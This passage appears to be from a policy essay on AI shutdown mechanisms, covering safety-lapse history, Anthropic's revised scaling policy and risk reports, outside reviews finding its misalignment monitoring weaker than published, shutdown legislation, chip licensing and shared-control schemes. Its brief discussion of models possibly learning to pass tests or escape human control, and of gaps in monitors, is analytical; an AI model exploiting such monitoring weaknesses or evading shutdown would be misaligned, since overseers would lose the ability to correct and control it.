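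In 2014, after a congressional committee asked, the Air Force denied that it had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair had used the checklist he described, but he was relying largely on memory decades later. The Air Force has the records, but it also has a strong reason not to admit such a thing. The story is plausible but unproven, and the argument for proof tests doesn't depend on it. Commanders who had to be able to launch within minutes had an obvious reason to dislike the locks, whatever they did about them. An AI company that has to keep its service running has a similar reason to dislike an off-switch.

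### How people get used to a fault

At Bhopal and on the Deepwater Horizon, people knew about some of the disabled safeguards and carried on. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how this can happen without anybody being reckless. The book is a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas away from the joints, and the design allowed for no damage to them. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a seal. They investigated, concluded that a seal could lose that much rubber and still be safe, and kept flying. Damage on later flights was within this new limit or slightly beyond it, and they revised the limit again. On a cold morning in 1986, a seal failed completely.

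Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed their rules, contrary to the common view that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. If the risk of disaster had been 1 in 25 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96 to the power of 24), so managers could not take those flights as proof that the shuttle was safe.

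Vaughan's idea is much easier to apply after an accident than before one. Engineers accept many small anomalies that turn out to be harmless, and an airline couldn't operate if it grounded its fleet for each one. A company can at least write down its limit before it sees the results and require somebody outside the project to approve any change. Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of accepting damage from falling foam, and the official investigation compared the two accidents.

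### Industries that do maintain their safeguards

Organizations can maintain equipment they rarely use. Airlines keep a good deal of equipment working that crews hardly ever need, despite constant pressure to save money. The large US passenger airlines went nearly 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person.

Drills are part of the reason. Airline pilots regularly practise engine failures and fires in a simulator, and can't keep flying passengers if they fail the checks. Airlines also have to repair faults by a deadline. An approved list for each type of aircraft shows which items may be broken at take-off and for how long, often three or ten days. After that the aircraft can't fly, so ignoring the fault soon costs more than fixing it.

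Pilots also report their own mistakes. Since 1976 they have sent confidential reports to NASA, which collects them for the US aviation regulator and has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The regulator therefore hears about many near misses that it would never have discovered by inspection.

Nuclear power stations depend more on inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at each operating station. Station staff test the emergency diesel generators about once a month, and they must shut the reactor down if a generator is out of order for longer than a set time. The commission can also order a station to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. The reactors stayed off for about two years.

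A test can itself leave a safety system disabled. When the Three Mile Island accident began in 1979, valves that should have let emergency cooling water through were closed, and the presidential commission thought that staff had probably left them closed after a test two days earlier. Somebody should therefore check after a proof test that everything is back in place.

Both industries have also had serious lapses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear station in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a liner about a centimetre thick. The commission had considered ordering an earlier shutdown but had let the owner, FirstEnergy, wait. FirstEnergy's alarm software failed before the 2003 blackout. The airlines' long run ended in January 2025, when a helicopter hit a passenger jet near Washington and 67 people died. Investigators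 then found that 85 very close passes between helicopters and aircraft had been recorded there in a little over three years, but nobody had acted on the records.

These industries also have advantages that an AI off-switch lacks. There are thousands of airliners, so faults turn up often enough for engineers to learn from them. An airline's managers know that a crash would be public within minutes. Operators need a licence, which the authorities can take away, whereas no AI developer needs a federal licence to train or sell a model in the United States.

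### Anthropic's promise to pause

Safety promises can lapse, just as equipment can fail. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy published in September 2023, set out the protections that models would need as they became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level of protections in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

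The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment before any emergency had tested it. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The same pressures make companies reluctant to stop in an emergency.

Anthropic at least made the change publicly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that withdrawing a commitment openly is more honest than breaking it silently later. He is right, and this case differs from that of NASA's seals, where the engineers didn't think they were lowering a standard. But the change also shows how little a voluntary promise restrains the company that made it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 20 months to May 2025 and five between 24 February and 8 July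 2026. Some of those revisions may well have been improvements, but an outsider who wanted to hold the company to its policy would have had to keep rereading it.

Anthropic dropped the promise, but after the incidents of summer 2026 both it and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the promise when doing so was expensive.

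The new policy drops the promise and relies more on disclosure. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted more transparency and accountability in its decisions, and it now publishes regular risk reports, some of them with outside review. The August report revealed a hidden fault of the kind that proof tests are meant to find. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a classifier, which is a program that screens for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic hadn't noticed. The gap affected Anthropic's protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons. A monthly test that covered this fault would have found it within a month, and after about two weeks on average. Anthropic therefore either had no monthly test or had one that didn't cover this fault.

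Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another lapse that Anthropic disclosed, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. The company deserves credit for publishing these lapses, since companies that publish less may have the same faults. But a company that discloses its faults voluntarily can also stop.

### Inspectors who need the company's permission

Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of the safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently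 ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If the risk is low for some reason other than the safeguards, it will rise as the models improve, even if nobody neglects the safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from hidden and widespread misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

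The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. But since 15 October, six METR staff have been able to use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article by Kanehiro Akinai (2026).

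Anthropic can still remove confidential information, however. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

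Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes and METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave. The criticism describes METR's powers fairly, but the visits still had some value, because METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and Anthropic fixed some of them.

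Cotra's more basic worry is that auditors have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report test scores, but training may simply have taught the models to pass the tests. This is a serious problem for audits of a model's behaviour, but it matters much less for a physical safeguard, because an inspector can open a breaker and see whether the chips stop.

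### What the shutdown proposals require

The AI Kill Switch Act now before the U.S. House of Representatives would require companies to "maintain" the ability to shut their systems down, but not to test it. The only audit it requires comes after a shutdown order. The bill does let the Department of Homeland Security demand documents and conduct investigations, so officials could ask for test records at any time, but a company that had never run a test would have none to show.

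Within 180 days of enactment, the department would also have to publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary. The bill's 30-day allowance for technical defects makes matters worse, because the 30 days start when the company discovers the defect, and a company that doesn't test its switch will discover it later. An airline also has a deadline for repairing a broken item on its approved list, but if it misses the deadline, the aircraft can't fly.

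California's proposals are better on this point. The recommendations published by the governor call for "verified" shutdown procedures and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Two recently signed laws would help supply the inspectors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The value of verification depends largely on whether "verified" means that an auditor has watched a shutdown or only read a description of one. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

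The same article describes a plan in the revised FRONTIER Act for civil penalties over near misses. The plan is a good idea if it fines companies for failing to report near misses, but if it fines them for having near misses, it would probably discourage them from reporting, which is the outcome the aviation system was built to avoid. California already has a confidential channel for reporting AI safety incidents, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Confidentiality helps, but it is weaker protection than a promise not to punish.

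*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended response protocols a year before the Hugging Face break-in. Bureau of AI goes further than the bills and advises companies to document who can disable each important system, how long it takes and what else stops working. It also advises them to then rehearse the procedure on paper, hold a live drill where they can, and keep the results, including the failures.

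### What a drill could look like

A data centre can test its breakers without shutting down completely. The 100 MW site from the earlier example has 50 blocks of computers, each with its own cut-off. If an inspector switches off one block for an hour every week, all 50 get a test within a year. The site loses about one hour of its total output a year, or roughly 0.01%. Some software companies already run similar tests. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to build a service that can survive it.

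Weekly tests of single blocks wouldn't reveal every shared fault. Fifty breakers might each open when tested alone but fail to open together if they all depended on one control panel or on one person who was unavailable. An occasional larger drill would find more of these problems and show customers what they need to keep running without AI. The staff need testing too, including at unpopular hours, because the alert about OpenAI's own network arrived at five on a Sunday morning in July.

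Chips with operating licences would partly test themselves, because every renewal shows that the authority's computers, the messages and the chip's lock still work together. If any of them breaks, the chip stops, which makes the fault obvious, so the owner complains and somebody repairs it. Engineers call this failing safe. These stoppages also annoy lawful owners, who may then look for a way round the lock, as the managers on the Deepwater Horizon did with their alarm.

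But an authority could renew every licence for ten years without learning that an owner had altered some of the chips to keep running after their licences ran out. To check, it could withhold licences from a few chips each month, chosen at random and without warning, and pay the owner for the lost time. If 5% of the chips had been altered in this way, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 1% had been altered, the sample would have to be about 300 for the same chance of finding one.

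## Who could abuse the switch, and how control can be divided

A reliable off-switch is also useful to someone with bad motives. Just threatening to use it might make a harmless developer drop a lawsuit, sign a contract it had refused, or change what its model tells people about an election. Officials could also shut down one firm and leave its competitor running.

Klaassen and Frazier find three gaps in kill-switch proposals, and each makes a different kind of abuse easier. If nobody has decided who gives the order, the most aggressive official can claim that authority. If nobody has decided what the order covers, it can cut off every user of a service because of what a few of them did. Without an agreed justification for the order, a company that suspects it is being punished cannot prove it.

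### Governments that already have an off-switch

Many governments can already order telecom companies to cut off the internet, and often do. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries in 2023. The total includes blocks on single platforms, such as a messaging app. Myanmar (85) and India (84) accounted for 57% of the 2024 total. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, followed by protests. Some governments also cut the connection to stop pupils cheating in exams.

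Democracies do this too. India's 84 shutdowns are one example. In August 2011, the San Francisco area's rail agency turned off mobile-phone service in some of its stations for about three hours to disrupt a planned protest.

A government might switch off an AI model because it disliked what the model told people or wanted something from the company. It would be less likely to do so to break up a protest, because the protesters could still phone one another. But the exam shutdowns suggest that once officials have a switch they can use with little consequence to themselves, they find uses for it that nobody mentioned when they asked for it.

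### Obeying first and going to court later

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to obey a shutdown order while it appealed. Civil-liberties lawyers object to this sequence in other settings because a government can get what it wants before the appeal is decided, even if it then loses. For example, a newspaper ordered to hold a story until after an election may win its appeal too late to inform voters.

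American courts call an order that stops speech in advance a prior restraint, and they are very suspicious of such orders. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made cinemas submit films to a censor. The justices said that a censor could hold up a film only briefly and had to go to court and prove the case to keep it off the screen. Under a similar rule for AI, the department would have to go to a judge within days and show that the model was dangerous, whereas the bill leaves it to the company to petition.

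It is uncertain how far that argument would succeed. Courts haven't settled whether a model's output counts as speech, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech at an early stage of a case. Stopping an agent that is breaking into hospital computer systems also has little to do with anyone's opinions. The case for acting before a hearing is strongest there, because the agent could spread before the hearing took place. The case is much weaker for an ordinary chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom would lose access without having done anything wrong.

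### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

The US government's two actions against Anthropic in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of these fears, although neither involved a physical switch. The Pentagon acted first, over the limits Anthropic put on military use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the appeals court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept them. The company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, according to the news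 site MeriTalk.

The statute lets an agency exclude a product to reduce the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt how it works. The head of the agency must also determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges accepted the government's account that Claude might fail when the military needed it. Anthropic trains limits into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas. The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because, in their view, the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

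The government had gone further in its court filings, arguing that Anthropic might manipulate its models to undermine the military's classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case about the other designation, didn't believe that officials feared this. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports her finding that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling it a risk. She called the government's appeal to national security an "empty invocation" and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. But DW reported that she had also said in March that officials were free to stop using Anthropic's products.

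Lin is surely right that any customer may stop buying. Claude also stayed on sale to the public throughout, so the exclusion was far milder than a shutdown. But it is worrying that officials used a power written with saboteurs in mind against a supplier that had told them openly what its product wouldn't do. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it, as did the American Civil Liberties Union.

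Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

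### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department's export order in June took models offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of the flaw. Anthropic said that recalling every model with such a narrow flaw would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

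According to Rozenshtein, the government describes the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. The "trusted partner" that demonstrated the flaw was reportedly Amazon, which supports this account because Amazon has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, so it stood to lose money by raising the alarm.

Other details look more like punishment. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that Commerce also imposed its licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name. If officials had named a dangerous ability instead, the order would have covered any competing model that had it, which Anthropic says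 includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, reports that ten days before the order, the White House chose a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed any compulsory licensing. The piece calls export control the "least answerable" tool the administration had. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism.

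None of this proves that officials acted out of spite. They may have seen a real danger and used the most readily available tool. But without a published standard, neither outsiders nor the next company deciding whether to refuse a Pentagon demand can tell a safety measure from a reprisal.

The courts would probably have been too slow to help. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to adakonig's *The Wrong Lever*. In the procurement dispute, Anthropic sued on 9 March. Lin granted a temporary injunction in late March but delayed its effect for a week so that the government could appeal, which made about three and a half weeks in total. At that speed, a judge would have restored Fable 5 roughly a week after the government did. The final rulings took nearly six months in San Francisco and more than six in Washington.

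### China's questions about the H20

Foreign governments worry that relying on American suppliers could let someone else stop an important system, as the Pentagon worried about relying on Anthropic. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of backdoors, or hidden ways into a device, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had said the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

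Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did. Beijing also had a commercial motive. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and over the following weeks it discouraged them from buying the H20. But the suspicion was reasonable in principle, because members of Congress were proposing to track the chips and a buyer can't easily check what billions of transistors do.

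America's allies have less reason to suspect a hidden switch, but they have seen Washington use one openly. According to CEPA, the June order angered Europeans, who lost access to Anthropic's best models without warning or a transition period. If every American chip needed a licence from Washington, a trade dispute could in theory shut down a European hospital's computers.

Fear that the switch could be abused would weaken the safeguard. A country that doesn't trust the holder of the switch will buy chips without one, or pay somebody to make them, and nobody can later stop those chips by withholding a licence. Buyers may therefore refuse chips with a switch unless they share control of it.

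### Nvidia's argument that one flaw endangers every chip

Five days after the Chinese summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He addressed American politicians as much as Chinese officials. He argued that a deliberate way to disable a chip is a permanent vulnerability that hackers and hostile states would look for. Since Nvidia sells the same designs to hospitals, banks and laboratories worldwide, a single flaw could endanger all of them. Reber accepted features such as a phone's remote wipe, because the owner chooses to use them. Nvidia later announced location-checking software that customers can likewise choose to install.

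Reber's main precedent was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted from 1993 for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had a key that let investigators listen in, and two government agencies each held half of it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system, and the project soon collapsed. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* also compares the bill in Congress to the Clipper chip, and warns that mandatory kill switches would threaten critical infrastructure.

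The Clipper comparison supports Reber less than it seems to, because the flaw Blaze found let users block government access but didn't give criminals access. A wiretapping scandal in Greece is better support. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over the wiretapping functions that Vodafone's Greek phone network had for lawful police use, and listened in on about 100 people, including the prime minister.

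Four months before Reber wrote, Petrie and colleagues had proposed their sealed "guarantee processor" in a paper that deals with much of the same problem. They want the whole mechanism to be open source, so that China, Nvidia's customers and independent researchers could all inspect it. The part that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the rest, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They would let the parties decide who sets the rules, from the chip's owner alone up to a quorum of states.

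Publishing the design wouldn't give the secret away, because cryptographers have long designed locks on the assumption that an enemy knows everything about them except the key. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend existing open designs for the processor, including Caliptra, which Nvidia helped to create. An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, however. Petrie and colleagues also accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

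How much damage a flaw could do depends on the kind of switch.

| Design | What a thief with the signing key could do | What a flaw in the design might allow |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Stop every chip that accepts the key | Mass shutdown, or a switch that never works |
| Operating licence | Keep chips running that the authority wants to stop | Mass shutdown, or chips that run without a licence |
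| Guarantee processor | Change the rules on every chip, if the key also signs updates | Either of the above, and possibly access to customers' data |

Reber's argument is strong against a stop command but weaker against an operating licence, because a thief who can make licences can't use them to turn anything off, and the licence reveals nothing about the customer's work. Somebody could still cause a mass shutdown by attacking the authority's computers until the licences expired. Because the guarantee processor handles all the data going in and out, it has the most useful functions and the most to steal.

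### Requiring three of five holders

One way to keep a single holder from abusing the switch is shared approval, where several holders share control and the switch works only if a set number of them agree.

In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to divide control by splitting a secret key, using school geometry. Suppose the key is the number at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of five people knows one other point on the curve. Three points are enough to fix a parabola, so any three people can work out the key. Two people learn nothing about it, because for every possible key, some parabola passes through it and their two points. Newer methods, called threshold signatures, let three holders sign an order without assembling the key in one place, where somebody could copy it.

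ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, has used a similar rule since 2010. Two sites in the United States hold its master key for protecting domain names. Each site has seven outside volunteers, and at least three of them must take part before anyone can use the key. ICANN normally holds four of these meetings a year, and it had to postpone one in February 2020 because a safe wouldn't open.

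Suppose that an AI off-switch has five holders and needs three. Each holder approves a justified order with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.1, and they decide independently. The switch works if exactly three, exactly four or all five approve. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five and five ways to choose four, so for a justified order the chance is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

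Each holder has a 10% chance of approving an unjustified order. Together, they let about 0.9% of attempts to abuse the switch succeed, and the switch works about 99.1% of the time when it should. With a single holder of the same judgement, those figures would be 10% and 90%.

| Approvals needed | Justified order goes through | Unjustified order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 41% |
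| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring all five holders to agree would block two in five justified orders. Requiring only one to agree would make abuse four times as likely as with a single holder, because the government could keep asking until it found one who was willing.

Officials could also get around a requirement that three of five holders approve an order by asking repeatedly. If they made an unjustified request every month for five years, and the holders considered each one afresh, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40%. A sensible rule would bar holders from reconsidering a rejected request without new evidence.

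### How to combine shared approval with licences

Shared approval works differently when chips need a licence to run. If the licence needs three of five signatures, the chips stop whenever at least three signatories fail to sign, even if they are only ill or offline. If people signed each daily renewal by hand and each was absent one day in ten, the chips would stop by accident about three times a year.

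Automatic renewal avoids this if each holder has their own computer and stop list. An owner's chips would then stop only after three holders had listed that owner. A central computer that signed for all five holders would be cheaper, but whoever ran it would control the switch alone.

Requiring more holders to refuse before the chips stop makes the switch harder to abuse, but it also makes a shutdown order easier to defy with stolen keys. If four of the five holders had to refuse, two signatures would keep the chips running, so an owner would have to steal or buy only two keys. If three had to refuse, the owner would need three keys to keep the chips running, and a government would need three to abuse the switch.

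### Pressure on all five at once

The calculation assumes that the holders act independently, and a government determined to misuse the switch will try to stop them from doing so. It could threaten their jobs, cut their budgets or show them all the same false intelligence. In the table, the rule of three approvals stays the same and only the holders' circumstances change.

| Circumstances | Justified order goes through | Unjustified order goes through |
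|---|---|---|
| Five independent holders | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Two can't be reached | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| Two always approve what the government wants | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Four copy whatever the fifth decides | 90% | 10% |
| Pressure makes each holder 90% likely to approve any order | 99.1% | 99.1% |

In the last row, the five holders give no protection and are worse than one honest person. Even if the pressure accompanied only one unjustified order in ten, such orders would succeed 10.7% of the time overall, about 12 times as often as with independent holders.

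Developers can also put pressure on the officials. A company that persuaded three of the five that every alarm was exaggerated would block any shutdown, and it could afford to hire them all when they left office.

Who holds the switch matters more than how many people hold it. Five members of a federal commission might not be independent, because one president could dismiss them. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for specific causes. A better group would owe their jobs to different people. For a switch on American data centres, it might consist of the federal cybersecurity agency, a panel of judges, the state where the developer has its headquarters, the state where the data centre stands, and a technical institute with its own funding. Competing developers should have no vote, because they would profit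 from a shutdown.

Exported chips would also need foreign holders. Petrie and colleagues' quorum of states could include the buyer's government, so that the US government couldn't shut down a Munich hospital's chips on its own. Their design could also let a country run a foreign developer's model permanently and privately on its own chips, without being able to copy it. That would remove the fear of a sudden cut-off, but nobody could then withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. China and the United States are unlikely to agree on enough holders that both trust, and if each could veto the other's shutdowns, the system might never stop anything.

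### Expiry dates, published rules and a judge

An abusive order does less harm if it ends automatically. A shutdown might lapse after seven days unless the holders renewed it, perhaps with approval from four of the five instead of three. Only about one unjustified renewal in 2,200 would then pass, though 8% of justified ones would fail. Expiry is dangerous if an AI system is really out of control, because power could return simply because a holder missed a meeting. In that case the holders could let the order lapse for ordinary customers and keep the affected machines locked until an inspector had cleared them.

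India's experience suggests that putting an expiry date on each order isn't enough to prevent long shutdowns. The government cut off the internet in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that indefinite shutdowns were unlawful and that officials must publish their orders, and later that year the government limited each order to 15 days. But officials in Kashmir kept issuing new orders, and fast mobile internet didn't return until February 2021, 18 months after the cut. The rules therefore have to limit the total length of a shutdown or require stronger evidence for each renewal.

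Published rules would make selective punishment easier to detect. An order could state the dangerous ability, the test that revealed it and the score that triggered the shutdown. Officials would then have to run the same test on competing models within a set time and stop any that failed. Under such a rule, Commerce would have had to explain in June why it had taken no action against GPT-5.5. Some evidence, such as a working method of attack, would have to stay secret to avoid helping attackers, but a judge could see it.

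Congress has already balanced speed against review for wiretaps. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The same deadline for AI shutdowns would let officials act at once, but would require them, rather than the company, to go to court. After the June outage, they would have had to apply by the 19th. Critics of the surveillance court complain that it hears mostly from the government, but an AI company would know about its own shutdown and could send lawyers.

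Judges can decide quickly when they have to. In June 1971 the US government went to court to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled in the newspaper's favour 15 days after the first restraining order.

Shared approval protects a company only if officials have no easier way to stop it. They took Fable 5 offline with only a letter from one department. If Congress divided control of a switch among five holders but left export law as it is, an official who couldn't persuade three of them could still send another letter. Congress would therefore have to make the shared procedure the only lawful way to shut down a model on safety grounds, but agencies would be reluctant to give up their existing powers.

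## What the public can do

The public has some say over the land, electricity, permits and staff that an AI company needs to grow, but it has no switch for stopping a data centre that is already running.

| Lever | Who decides | How long it takes | Does it stop running machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | City council or county board | Usually months | No, only new buildings and extensions |
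| Moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects | City, county or state | Often weeks to pass, then commonly in force for six months to a year | No |
| Grid connection | Utility, under rules set by the state's utility commission | Months to years | Not normally |
| Air and water permits | State environmental agency | As little as three weeks in Texas | Only generators that lack a permit or lose one |
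| Elections and ballot measures | Voters | Fixed dates, plus the time to pass a law | Not directly, but the winners can change the law |
| Refusal to work | Employees | Days | Possibly |

Planning is the most local of these powers. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for officials who oppose the building boom, argues that developers count on getting approval before a community has assessed the project. A council can refuse to rezone farmland, or set limits on noise and water use. But if the land already has the right zoning, the council may have to approve the project. Once a developer has its permits and has started building, a later council usually can't revoke them.

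State utility commissions set the rates and grid connection terms for large customers. Their hearings are public, and voters elect the commissioners in about ten states. In November 2025, Georgia's voters replaced two Republican commissioners with Democrats who had campaigned against rising bills.

### Nearly 500 local pauses, three delayed projects

US local governments passed more than 300 data center bans and pauses between 2023 and the end of June 2026, the vast majority of them in 2026 (Chang, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, 2026). By 7 October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed one (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). In California alone, local governments had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June (Ortiz, *California cities pull the plug on data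 centers*, 2026).

In July, New York's governor issued the first statewide moratorium, covering the largest new data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures, and 40 of the results favoured restrictions or opposed development (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes have delayed very little so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed each project and found about 21 gigawatts (GW) planned in areas with a moratorium. It expected delays to only three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. By comparison, the firm expects 38 GW of new capacity in 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), by the firm's analysts, explains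 that many of the exposed projects already had legal protection or didn't need the affected permit until after the pause ended.

SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to people who invest in data centres, and an audit of planned projects misses those that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, used a different method and found a much larger effect, with opponents blocking or delaying $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025 alone. But in an interview that McKibben describes in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, Clara Summer, a public advocate on the PJM grid, explains that a developer may apply for the same data centre in four or five places. A project that one town blocks may therefore open in another.

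By a rough calculation, losing 2.3 GW would set the industry back by only about two weeks. The 2.3 GW is 6% of the capacity expected in 2027. If computing power would otherwise grow 2.6-fold in a year, and the moratoria prevent 6% of the addition, it would grow 2.50-fold instead.

State governments could do much more. Barkin and colleagues expect 62 GW of new American capacity in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. About 30 GW of that was in states where a candidate in November's elections wanted a pause. If all 30 GW were lost, the setback would be about four and a half months by the same calculation. That is an extreme case, because not all of those candidates won and most of the projects would be late rather than cancelled.

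### How a pause in Texas began and ended

Texas is the largest American market for data centres, and its governor, Greg Abbott, had courted them for a decade. In 2015 he signed a law giving large ones a 20-year exemption from sales tax. By the summer of 2026 rural communities were protesting about power and water, and Abbott was three months from an election.

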